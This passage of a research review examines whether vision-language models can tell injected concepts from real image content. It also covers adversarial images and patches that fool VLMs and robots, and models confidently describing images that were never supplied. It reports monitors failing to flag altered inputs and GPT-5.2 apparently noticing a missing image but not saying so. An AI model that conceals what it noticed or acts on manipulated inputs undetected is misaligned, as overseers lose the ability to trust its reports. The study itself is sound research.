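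Gemma reports some concepts fairly dependably and others hardly ever, which supports the case for limited access. The researchers also sampled Gemma's answers with some randomness, running each of the 150 concepts five times. Of the 750 answers, 32.1% were correct thought reports. If every concept had been equally likely to succeed, about 128 of the 150 should have succeeded at least once. Only 70 did, and those 70 must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of their runs on average.

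Another possible reason, besides access, is that some vectors are better at producing their own names. To distinguish these explanations, it would help to compare each concept's rate with how often it appears when the researchers ask for any word, and to check whether the concepts Gemma detects in text-only conversations are the ones it calls thoughts in this task.

Lindsey found that Claude was more willing to accept an unrelated word as its intended answer if the word's concept had been injected beforehand, but one result counts against extending this finding to Gemma. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a picture, asked what the main object was, wrote the answer for it, and then asked whether it had intended that answer. Gemma accepted the right object in 97% of trials and rejected an unrelated word in 99%. When they injected the unrelated word's concept beforehand, acceptance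 never rose above 1.3%. Gemma may lack comparable access to its earlier states, or it may just compare the word with the picture, which doesn't require such access.

The simplest form of the sceptical account fails for Gemma, which gave about nine times as many exact names when asked about thoughts as when asked for any word. The sceptical account is still the best one for most of the other models. Even Gemma could have a mechanism that registers unusual activity and gets the concept's name from the vector, if that mechanism lets Gemma give the name only under certain prompts.

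### What other models and other tests could add

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment yet, so the positive result rests on one model from 2025. The closest comparison across many models is *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026), which tested whether 11 VLMs can track which part of the input supplied a piece of information. Both sources are outside the model, so a model could pass this test and still mistake an injected concept for an object.

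An online post, *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, describes related edits in another VLM. Replacing "dog" with "cat" inside the model made it describe a cat, but the description kept the spots of the Dalmatian in the photograph. Replacing "car" with "plane" added a sky that was not in the image. These edits suggest that internal changes can cause false visual reports in models other than Gemma. They don't show whether the model could tell an injected concept from the image, because it was not asked about injected thoughts.

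The choice of concepts may also have affected the rates. All 150 are concrete nouns, whereas Lindsey found that Claude was best at noticing abstract ones such as "justice" and "betrayal". An injected "betrayal" would be harder to mistake for an object in a grey square, so a model might sort abstract concepts more accurately. The study also lacks a version of Singh and colleagues' planted prompt. Giving Gemma a blank image and text urging it to think about airplanes, with no injection, would show whether its thought reports are specific to injections.

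A concept that becomes active during normal processing might be weaker than an injected one or spread over different layers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came closer to a natural test. They had Gemma write "This is a photo of a Y", where Y was the pictured object, while telling it either to imagine some other object or not to think about it. In layers 37 to 61, the model's activations pointed more towards the other object when Gemma was told to imagine it than when it was told not to think about it, for 95% to 99% of concepts. The researchers compared only the activations. Asking Gemma afterwards whether the other object had been in the photograph would test whether it can identify the source of content it produced itself.

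## What makes a model treat content as something it saw

Gemma can report the same injected concept as a thought under one prompt and as a visible object under another, so the concept alone doesn't determine which one the model reports. The report might also depend on the labels around the input, the content's position in the sequence, how the activations represent it, or the layer at which it arrives. Several experiments have varied these cues, some by changing the input and others by changing activations between the picture and the answer.

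### Pictures with the wrong caption

Hua and colleagues studied a simpler choice, between two sources outside the model. They paired photographs with captions written for other photographs. A model might receive a picture of a giraffe at a window with a caption about kites flying over water. They then asked the model what was in either the image or the caption. Because the two had nothing in common, they could tell from each answer which one the model had used.

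GPT-5.4-mini judged whether an answer matched the image, the caption or neither, and agreed with human judges on 88 of 100 answers. Hua and colleagues left out the answers that matched neither and gave each model a selectivity score:

S = P(answer comes from the requested source) − P(answer comes from the other source)

If 90 of 100 answers come from the requested source and 10 from the other, S is 0.8. S is 1 if the model always uses the requested source and −1 if it always uses the other. A score of 0 means the request makes no difference.

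Ten of the 11 models scored above zero, and Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to 1. The exception was InstructBLIP-7B. Its design always puts the image first, which may bias its answers. Scores were generally higher for larger models and for models whose input format uses special tokens to mark where the image starts and ends.

### Labels against content

The markers alone could lead a model to treat content as something it saw. It could link the word "image" in the question to whatever is between the image markers. Models can use labels in this way. When Hua and colleagues called the picture "Dax" and the caption "Wug" and asked for one or the other, Gemma and Qwen answered almost perfectly.

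Hua and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-14B with the markers removed and with them swapped, putting the word "Caption:" in front of the picture and the image markers around the sentence. Selectivity fell in both cases but stayed clearly positive. If the models relied only on the markers, it should have fallen to about 0 when the markers were removed and about −1 when they were swapped. When the labels contradicted the content, the models mostly answered according to the content.

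Image tokens are easy to recognise without a label. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Before the language model's first layer, the average similarity is 0.33 between two image tokens and 0.10 between two caption tokens, but only 0.02 between an image token and a caption token. A simple classifier told the two kinds apart with 99.9% accuracy.

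The classifier's success doesn't by itself show that the model uses this difference. Savietto and colleagues trained classifiers to detect colours in the activations of Qwen and Gemma that were right more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers tried to change the colour a model reported by using the directions the classifiers had learned, they succeeded in only 3.7% of attempts. A classifier can pick up any difference that separates its examples, including one the model doesn't use. Models still found the picture when it had the wrong label, which is better evidence that they use the properties of image tokens.

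The effect of the markers also depended on the question. Models still answered questions about the image correctly whatever happened to the markers, but their accuracy on questions about the caption fell to about chance. A prompt contains other text besides the caption, including the question itself, so only the label makes a sentence a caption. In Qwen, the markers hardly mattered when Hua and colleagues asked about "the text" instead, but they mattered a great deal when the question was about "the document". Apparently a short sentence fits the word "text" well enough, but not "document".

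A similar pattern appears in models that only read text. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), their internal representation of who wrote a passage depends more on the passage's style than on the tags around it.

However, the layers evidently copy information from the markers into the tokens beside them, and it remains there when the markers are removed. Hua and colleagues ran a model with the markers in place and saved its activations at the image and caption tokens. They then removed the markers, ran the model again and put the saved activations back. Selectivity partly recovered, rising from near zero to about 0.6 in Gemma and Qwen for questions about the caption.

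### Vectors that reverse the answer

Hua and colleagues next looked for changes to the activations that would make a model answer from the wrong source. Using 4,000 examples, they trained one vector to add to the image's part of the sequence and another to add to the caption's. On 100 new examples, adding vectors at the markers pushed Qwen's selectivity close to −1 over a wide range of layers, meaning that the model described the caption when asked about the picture, and vice versa. Swapping the markers themselves had never brought selectivity close to −1.

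The vectors worked best in early and middle layers. In Gemma, they stopped working by the middle of the model. After that point, changing how the markers or the content are represented no longer affects which one the model uses.

The vectors may rewrite an internal record of the source, but training could have found other ways to produce the same answer. In Qwen and InternVL, a single vector added at the first or last token of the prompt also caused many errors, though usually fewer. A vector at the last token might only change which source the model takes the question to be about. The vectors also damaged the models' writing. Asked about a photograph of a plate of food whose caption mentioned two road signs, Qwen began, "Two with arrows pointing each other det." Hua and colleagues therefore claim only to have found where source information is easiest to manipulate, not to have isolated the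 signal that carries it.

### Concepts added on the way in

Unlike a caption, an injected concept appears nowhere in the input. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts at several points between the picture and the answer, and asked Gemma-3-27B the same three questions as before. The table shows selected results for a plain grey image, with strength again given as the relative strength α.

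| Where the vector entered | Kind of vector | Strength | Concept reported as seen | "Yes" to an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | Visual concept | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% |
| Image tokens, before the first layer | Visual concept | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | Visual concept | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | Visual concept | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | Random | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% |

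Visual concept vectors, built from the activations that pictures of the concepts cause, produced false sightings in about half of the trials at the better settings. Gemma almost never reported these concepts as injected, even though it had been told in the prompt that injections might occur, and it never correctly named one as a thought.

Gemma can detect at least some tampering at the image tokens, since it reported an injection for nearly half of the random vectors. Those vectors were four times as strong as the concept vectors in the row above, so the comparison isn't even, and Gemma never flagged them at the earlier layers tested. It probably misses the concept vectors because they resemble what a picture would have put there, whereas a random vector resembles nothing in particular.

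The result for text-based vectors supports this. When the researchers added a concept's text-based vector at the image tokens, it acted like noise. Gemma never mentioned the concept at any layer or strength, and at high strength it reported an injection about as often as it did for a random vector (50% and 49%). It often claimed to see a stock object, such as a cat, and then named a matching thought, such as "curiosity".

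A concept's text and visual vectors grow more alike in later layers. The text vector closest to a concept's visual vector belonged to the same concept in 4% of cases at layer 13, 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53. Wybitul and colleagues found that the representations of words and pictures overlap from the first layer in a smaller Gemma model, but an overlap that a careful search can find may be too slight for the model to treat a text vector as part of a picture.

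Whether a model reports content as seen or thought seems to depend on the vector's position as well as its form. Visual vectors can also lead to thought reports if they are added at the answer positions, where a picture would never produce them. At layer 29, they led to correct thought reports in 6.7% of trials, about as often as text vectors did (5.3%). These rates are low, but the rate at the image tokens was zero.

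The false sightings at the image tokens may not be errors of judgement, since the model has no other evidence about the picture. The results with random vectors are more informative because they suggest that Gemma says "yes" when its activations look abnormal, whether or not they came from the image.

### When the model takes in the picture

When shown a picture of an object such as a laptop, Gemma rarely reported an "airplane" injected at the answer positions. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used this effect to find out when the picture starts to influence the answer.

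They first ran the model on the grey image and saved its activations at all 256 image tokens. They then showed it the laptop and replaced the activations at the image tokens with the saved grey ones from a chosen layer onwards. The rest of the sequence could copy information about the laptop only in the layers before the replacement, but it kept whatever it had copied by then.

| Picture available to the model | Correct thought reports |
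|---|---|
| Grey image throughout | 34.7% |
| Real object, replaced from layer 5 | 32.7% |
| Real object, replaced from layer 15 | 33.3% |
| Real object, replaced from layer 25 or later | 0.7% to 2.7% |
| Real object throughout | 2.7% |

The laptop had no effect if grey tokens replaced its image tokens by layer 15, but the thought reports stayed suppressed if the replacement came at layer 25 or later. The information that suppresses the reports must therefore leave the image tokens between those two layers. The researchers tested no layers in between, so they can't locate this more precisely.

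This roughly matches the layers where visual concept vectors work. Adding them at layers 5 to 21 produced false sightings, but adding them at layers 29 and 37 had no effect. The researchers' explanation is that the rest of the sequence no longer takes information from the image by then.

That explanation looks incomplete, because the late replacements did change the answers. With the laptop's tokens replaced at layer 25, 33 or 41, Gemma reported the injected concept as the visible object in 69% to 77% of trials. If it had finished reading the picture by layer 25, it should have kept naming the laptop. The model may instead detect early that the picture contains an object and only later identify which object it is. Replacing the later tokens would then remove the object's identity but not the information that an object is there, so the model would name the injected "airplane". Khezresmaeilzadeh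 and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that they did not measure a separate signal for the presence of an object.

### Changing what colour a model reports

In the table of entry points, a visual concept added before the first layer had no effect, even though the picture enters the language model at that point. Savietto and colleagues got large effects there with the replacement method that turned a red rose blue.

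They tested it on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours, and tried to turn each colour into each of the others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the new colour in 84.7% of attempts, InternVL2.5-8B in 88.4% and Gemma-3-12B in 95.7%. These vectors came from averaged activations, while vectors from trained classifiers mostly failed.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different changes. Recolouring a rose changes one property of an object that the model already detects in the picture. Adding an airplane to a grey square requires an object where there is none, and the strengths tested at the first layer may have been too low for that. The models also differed in size. Even with the replacement method, shape was much harder to change than colour. In photographs, the method changed the shape in 25.8% of attempts in Gemma, 19.7% in Qwen and 1.1% in InternVL. Savietto and colleagues suspect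 that the plain shapes they used to build the vectors are too unlike the shapes of real objects.

They also found false sightings that involved no tampering. For example, they asked models whether an image contained a purple heart when it actually contained purple stars and blue hearts. The more closely another object's vector resembled that of the purple heart, the more often the models wrongly said yes. When a purple heart was present, similar objects made the models more likely to miss it. The correlations between similarity and accuracy were strong, from −0.69 to −0.97, but they are based on averages over groups of trials, which usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is in single trials.

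A model that reports a purple heart here is right that both "purple" and "heart" came from the image, but it has combined them wrongly. A report can therefore be false even when the model knows where the content came from, and someone can exploit this.

### Images altered to mislead

An adversarial image has small pixel changes that shift a model's internal representation of it but that a person barely notices, if at all. Image classifiers have had this weakness for more than a decade. Vision-language models inherit it through their vision encoders, but they produce a false description instead of a wrong category. In experiments by Zini and colleagues, for example, a model described the tank as an ambulance.

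Suppose a monitor could tell perfectly whether content reached a model through its image input. For the zebra with the injected pizza, it would show that the pizza did not come from the photograph, so the overseer would know to disregard it. For the altered tank, it would correctly show that the ambulance came from the image, which would give the overseer no warning. Better source monitoring protects against disturbances inside the model but not against altered inputs.

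Large commercial models have this problem too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested altered images on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted a success when a model described a scene they had chosen instead of the one in the original picture. Across several combinations of method and model, the highest success rate was 97%, and the highest when they prepared the images without any access to the model under test was 93%. Newer models may resist better.

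A shift in the internal representation doesn't always change the model's answer. In *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B mention a coconut in its descriptions of 200 ordinary photographs. They classed 38 images as susceptible, meaning that the search for an alteration met its target and the description mentioned a coconut. They classed another 153 as resistant because the search fell short of its target.

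To find where the two groups diverged, the researchers used the logit lens to rank "coconut" among the roughly 152,000 tokens the model can produce. At the point where the picture enters the language model, the alteration had raised "coconut" by about 5,700 places for susceptible images and 3,600 for resistant ones. By the last layer, "coconut" ranked about 3,800 places higher than with the unaltered photograph for susceptible images, but about 1,600 places lower for resistant ones. The language model's layers had apparently preserved the false content in the first group and suppressed it in the second.

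Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model, not the vision encoder, determines the outcome. That is a strong conclusion to draw from correlations in one model with one target word, and the groups already differed somewhat at the start. Another of their measurements needs checking. After the model had written "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next token for all 200 images, altered or not. The researchers take this for a fixed property of the model, but accidentally leaving the image out of the measurement would give the same result.

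If the main finding holds, a model treats content from the image as seen partly because it fits with everything else the model has computed. The model reported a nonexistent coconut most often in pictures such as those of trucks and trains, and never in those of birds or beds. The researchers suggest that a false object fits more easily into a cluttered scene than into one with an obvious description.

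Altered images may also leave traces that the model's answer doesn't show. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studied models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. The model's confidence could still look plausible after an image was altered, but the pattern of its scores across a collection of general descriptions helped a separate program detect the alteration. Such a program checks whether the content produces a normal pattern of scores, which a check on the channel alone cannot do.

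### Robots that act on altered images

In a robot, a false representation of the scene can directly cause a wrong movement. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) compared three vision-language-action models on simulated tasks such as putting an object in a basket. OpenVLA-OFT acts immediately, DeepThinkVLA writes a plan first, and RD-VLA refines an internal state several times before it acts. The table shows how often each model completed its task.

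| Model | Normal images | Random noise | Small, deliberately chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Noise did little harm to the first two models, while much smaller changes chosen to mislead did a great deal of harm. These two models failed because of what the changes represented to them, not because the picture had become hard to read. RD-VLA failed under both kinds of change.

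There is little evidence that the written plan explains DeepThinkVLA's better result. When Trinh and colleagues switched the plan off, they found no clear difference under noise. In a milder version of the test with chosen changes, the plans changed, and larger changes in the plan went with larger changes in the movement (a correlation of 0.44 over 3,000 cases). The false picture may have altered the plan, which then altered the movement, or it may have altered both separately. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that an altered image can change what a driving model does without changing its written rationale.

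The effect also occurs outside simulation. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports tests on a physical robot, with 50 trials of each task in each condition. With a misleading patch in view, the robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another.

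Removing the false content may not undo the damage. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), Wu, Guo and colleagues let a simulated robot act with a misleading patch in its camera images, then removed the patch and let the same model continue. When the patch first began to affect its movements, the robot could still complete 77.9% of its tasks. Two seconds later, it could complete only 36.2%.

The drop was larger than clumsy movement alone would cause. When the researchers disturbed the robot's movements by the same amount in arbitrary directions, without a patch, it completed 87% to 90% of its tasks. The patch had steered it into situations that were unusually hard to recover from. By then the camera images were accurate again, and any report based on them could have been accurate too, so an overseer who looked only at the current report would find nothing wrong with it.

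### Is there a source label inside the model?

A source label might be a tag that stays with a piece of content through the model's layers, so that "pizza" is already marked as coming from the image when the model produces its answer. Alternatively, there might be no such tag, and the model might infer the source from the available evidence when it needs one.

The best evidence for a tag is the trace that markers leave in neighboring tokens. But this trace is tied to a position in the sequence rather than to a particular concept. In the zebra case, the added vector turned each image token by only about 11 degrees, so the tokens would have kept whatever marked them as part of an image, and that mark would have applied to the pizza too. A model that infers the source from form and position would give the same answer, so the false sightings at the image tokens are compatible with both accounts.

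The late replacements distinguish them better. The researchers injected the concept only at the answer positions, so it was never in an image token and could not have picked up a tag from one. The image tokens had turned grey, yet Gemma reported the concept as visible in about three-quarters of trials. Something in the context, presumably the early information that the picture showed an object, was enough to make Gemma treat an unattached concept as something it saw.

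This is evidence that the model infers a concept's source rather than reading it from a stored tag. A sceptic can accept the result but doubt the inference, and argue that the model had to name an object and "airplane" was the most available noun. On either account, the answer did not come from a stored tag.

Good models can easily tell a picture from a caption because image tokens and text tokens differ so much. A concept injected in the right form at the right position lacks this difference, so the model can't use it to detect the injection. A model could still have a general signal for "this is from the image" that is separate from any concept. Researchers could look for it by taking the average difference between image tokens and text tokens, then adding or removing that difference while leaving the rest of the activation alone. If the model then described a giraffe in the image as something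 it had read about, in normal sentences and with every other detail intact, that would be good evidence for a separate signal. If the giraffe faded from the answer, the model's knowledge of the source would be hard to separate from its representation of the content.

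## Do injected concepts explain ordinary false descriptions?

Vision-language models describe things that aren't there even when no experimenter interferes. A model may mention a fork when describing a picture of only a plate, or interpret an X-ray that the user forgot to attach. These errors could arise as in the zebra case, except that the concept became active without an injection, or they could come from learned associations between words such as "plate" and "fork".

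### Injected objects in everyday captions

In November 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues looked for a link. For each of 108 photographs, they picked an object that was absent according to the labels, then asked Gemma-3-27B for a one-sentence caption. The prompt didn't mention thoughts or injections.

With nothing injected, no caption mentioned the absent object. When the researchers added the object's visual concept vector at the image tokens in layer 21, 87% of captions mentioned the object. Injecting random directions or unrelated concepts never had this effect. Injecting the object's concept while the model wrote the caption was less effective, and the object appeared in 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4.

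The researchers also asked directly about the absent object, for example "Is there a pizza in the image?" Gemma wrongly answered yes for 7% of photographs without an injection and for 12% to 19% with one. Injecting unrelated concepts or random directions caused similar increases, so the choice of concept had little effect on the rise.

If Gemma took the injected pizza for part of the picture, it should have said yes when asked about it, as it did for 96% of the photographs that really contained the object. Sceptics can easily explain the difference between its captions and its answers. The vector makes "pizza" a likely noun in a caption, but the yes-or-no question already contains that noun, and the vector does little to make "yes" more likely. Alternatively, a direct question may lead the model to look for other signs of a pizza, such as an outline or a position on a table, which the vector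 doesn't supply.

Gemma's spontaneous mistakes had the opposite pattern. It sometimes said yes when asked whether the absent object was there, but never mentioned that object in a caption. This is only weak evidence of a different cause, because a spontaneous caption error would usually involve something that suits the scene, and the researchers counted only the object they had chosen.

The captions show that adding a concept to a model's activations is enough to produce a false description of a real photograph. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open how often concepts become active this way without being injected. To find out, researchers would have to collect false captions that models produce unaided and check whether the concept of the false object was active beforehand.

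### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

False descriptions are easier to study when the model has been given no image, because nothing in a picture can have prompted them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that was never supplied. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets details wrong about an input it did receive.

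The test for mirages used 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting and floor plans. Models received the questions without any images. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas license plate number as "BYR 3342" and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

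Asadi and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the 2025 models they tested answered this way more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless the answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a confident answer that described nothing would also count.

Other studies found very different rates. Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about medical images that he had left out. They invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, July 2026). *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models, but it counted answers about blank and unrelated images. Those failures differ from describing a missing image, because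 a model that receives a black square has evidence that there is nothing to describe.

The invented medical findings lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose a nonexistent brain scan, chest X-ray, heart trace, tissue slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered it, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. The researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which probably encouraged such answers. The description of the patient evidently affected the invented findings too. In Vohra's study, Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response about a 65-year-old white man with a mole, while GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients with a missing chest X-ray.

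### Right answers without the picture

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly without images and 76% with them. Part of the 48% is luck, because random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

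The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests they used for this comparison. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. This is surprising, because the model had the same questions in both conditions and had now also been told, correctly, that there was no image.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different ways. When told that the image is missing, it guesses cautiously from the facts in the question. Otherwise, it behaves as though it had an image and describes what the image would show. Writing that description may draw on associations between the wording of a question and its answer that the model doesn't use when it guesses deliberately.

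The drop in accuracy shows that the model's assumption about the image matters, but it doesn't show that the model forms anything like a picture. The instruction to guess may have made the model more cautious or made the prompt's format less like that of the questions in its training data. The instruction also followed a system prompt that still referred to the "provided image(s)", and this contradiction may have caused some of the drop. All the results come from one model.

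In another experiment, they trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the large vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from those written for real X-rays. A model can therefore give correct answers and convincing visual explanations without an internal picture. However, this model had learned the patterns of one test, so a general model may reach its answers differently.

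### Three explanations of a mirage

The explanation closest to the injection experiments is that the question activates visual content, which the model then treats as evidence. For example, a question about a mole might activate the features that photographs of melanoma normally produce. This explanation fits the view that models infer where content came from, since these features would resemble ones produced by an actual image.

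On a more sceptical account, the model only continues the text. Answers to questions about moles often mention melanoma, so the model mentions it too, and it writes "the image shows" because such answers usually contain those words.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, derive a reason why training would leave room for either. A vision-language model learns to predict an answer A from a question Q and an image V. Suppose one model uses the image as well as possible and another ignores it but makes the best use of the question. The difference between their average losses, the quantity that training reduces, is

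H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H stands for uncertainty about the answer, first given only the question and then given both the question and the image. If the answer is nearly predictable from the question alone, the difference between the two uncertainties is close to zero, and training does little to favor a model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing images, so training never penalizes a model for describing an image that isn't there.

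Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that a model without an image averages over the images that might have accompanied the question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) · p(v | q)

The sum is over possible images v, each weighted by how likely it is for that question, given the training data. Photographs are usually added to medical collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the lean towards disease.

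For example, suppose 70% of the mole photographs in a model's training data show melanoma. A model that imagines a random photograph from this collection and reads it correctly will answer "melanoma" 70% of the time, and so will a model that has only learned how often the word follows such questions. The two explanations can therefore predict the same answers, so counting mirages can't distinguish them.

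When Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B further training on ordinary examples, in which every question came with the right image, its rate of mirages on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. This supports their account of how training produces mirages, but it doesn't support the idea that the model imagines an image.

In a third explanation, the prompt plays a larger role. "What is the license plate number shown?" presupposes a picture, and a model may answer as if there were one even if it has detected that there is none. When Asadi and colleagues added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through a programming interface, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment removed the difference.

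Demands for a short answer can have a similar effect. In *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports how often its models tried to answer questions about charts from scientific papers after it had removed the charts. Some prompts had strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", that a model could not follow while also pointing out that the chart was missing. In their own test, Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to answer directly.

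| Model | What the model received | Date of result | Looser prompt | Prompt demanding a direct or strictly formatted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No image | December 2025 | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | No image | December 2025 | 54% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Blank or wrong images | October 2026 | 44.7% | 89.9% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over admitting that it couldn't answer. If so, the model noticed that the image was missing but didn't report it. But strict formats can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions under the looser prompts, and the format made no difference to GPT-5.1.

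The standard prompt in the injection study also differed from these prompts by offering "nothing" as a possible answer to what the model saw. Gemma's answers in that study may therefore understate how readily it describes absent objects when a question assumes they are present.

### Looking for mirages in the activations

If different processes can produce the same answer, the model's activations may help to tell them apart. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a classifier could detect mirages from activations when the model did have the image. The tests used Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model.

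You can't tell from an answer alone whether a model used the picture, so the researchers asked each question with and without it. They labeled the answer given with the picture "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer without the picture in largely the same words, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the picture, the model said that it couldn't see one or wasn't sure. These labels are rough, because a model might read an X-ray properly and still reach the answer it would have given without seeing it.

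To keep the classifier from relying on the topic, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the rewording changed the label. They then trained one classifier on the activations and another on the words of the answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the results for a classifier trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image.

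| Model and test | Words only | Activations | Difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, radiology (VQA-RAD) | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis, academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis, expert medicine (MedXpertQA) | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, radiology (VQA-RAD) | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen, expert medicine (MedXpertQA) | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

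The activations contained some information about mirages that the words didn't, though in several rows the gain was small. The high figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the researchers defined the labels by comparing the answers from the two runs. A classifier given the difference between those runs may mostly be detecting what defined the label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model builds false visual content, which they call a spurious image. In the other, it answers from patterns in the text. They expect spurious images mainly in the radiology test, where the activations separated the two labels best. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like cases there as questions that a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% for the academic test and 50% for the other medical test.

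The text of the radiology questions also gave Ovis little help. On average, the model was less confident in the correct answer after reading the question than after reading only "What is the answer?", whereas in the other two tests the question made it more confident. This doesn't show that Ovis used an imagined picture instead of the text, because a mirage doesn't have to be correct, and a model that relies entirely on text could be confidently wrong.

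Other results fit the proposal less well. The researchers trained separate classifiers on questions that did and didn't seem to need an image. This should have improved accuracy if the two groups involved different processes, but accuracy stayed at about 60%. They also found no trace of mirages in the vision encoder. Most importantly, nobody showed that an imagined fracture was active before the model described one. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds as a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational.

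### Evidence that would separate the explanations

When a concept becomes active inside the model would help show what caused a false description. Suppose a model captions a picture of a plate and mentions a fork that isn't there. If the concept of a fork was already active at the image tokens before the caption began, the error would resemble those that researchers produce by injection. If it became active only after the model had written "a plate and", the text would be the more likely cause. Researchers would also have to compare these cases with correct captions of similar plates, because a plate may always activate "fork" slightly.

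Gemini gave a range of diagnoses over 200 runs of the same prompt, though its activations before the first word should have been practically identical each time. So any image it had assumed by then was too vague to determine the diagnosis, which must have depended on the random choice of words as the model wrote. A more definite picture could still have formed during the writing, since each new word becomes part of the model's input.

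Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that a concept's visual and text vectors differ considerably in Gemma's earlier layers. Finding the visual form of melanoma in those layers during a mirage about it would support the explanation that the model represents a spurious image, while finding only the text form would suggest ordinary word prediction. When a user attaches nothing, there are no image tokens, so researchers would have to look for the visual form at the positions of the words.

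Researchers could then remove the concept's visual form. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that subtracting an object's vector from the residual stream stopped models from naming the object, even though the image still showed it. Because subtraction can stop a true report, stopping a false one would prove little by itself. The test would be more convincing if removing the visual form of melanoma before the model started answering prevented the false description, but the model could still discuss melanoma when asked about it in words.

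To test the third explanation, researchers could keep the question the same and vary only whether the prompt asserts an image exists or allows the reply "no image". They could also look for an internal signal that the image is missing. If that signal were present while the model described an X-ray, the model would have registered that the image was missing but failed to report it. If the signal were absent, the prompt might have misled the model about its input.

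Each explanation may also account for more of the false descriptions in some models than in others. In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family produced fewer mirages on blank and wrong images, with rates falling from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion. Newer models are not reliably better. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 gave confident answers about missing images 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Four months later, GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5, though the test may have been slightly different. No group seems to have published a missing-image rate for any model released since July 2026.

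## Do a robot's words match what it sensed and did?

When a model describes an X-ray that nobody supplied, its words are almost the only evidence of what happened inside it. A robot also moves, and researchers can measure its movement without trusting what it writes. If a robot writes a plan to use its left hand but reaches with its right, the plan is a poor guide to what caused the movement. Researchers can also compare the robot's statements with its surroundings and the outcome of its task.

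### Reading a word before the model writes it

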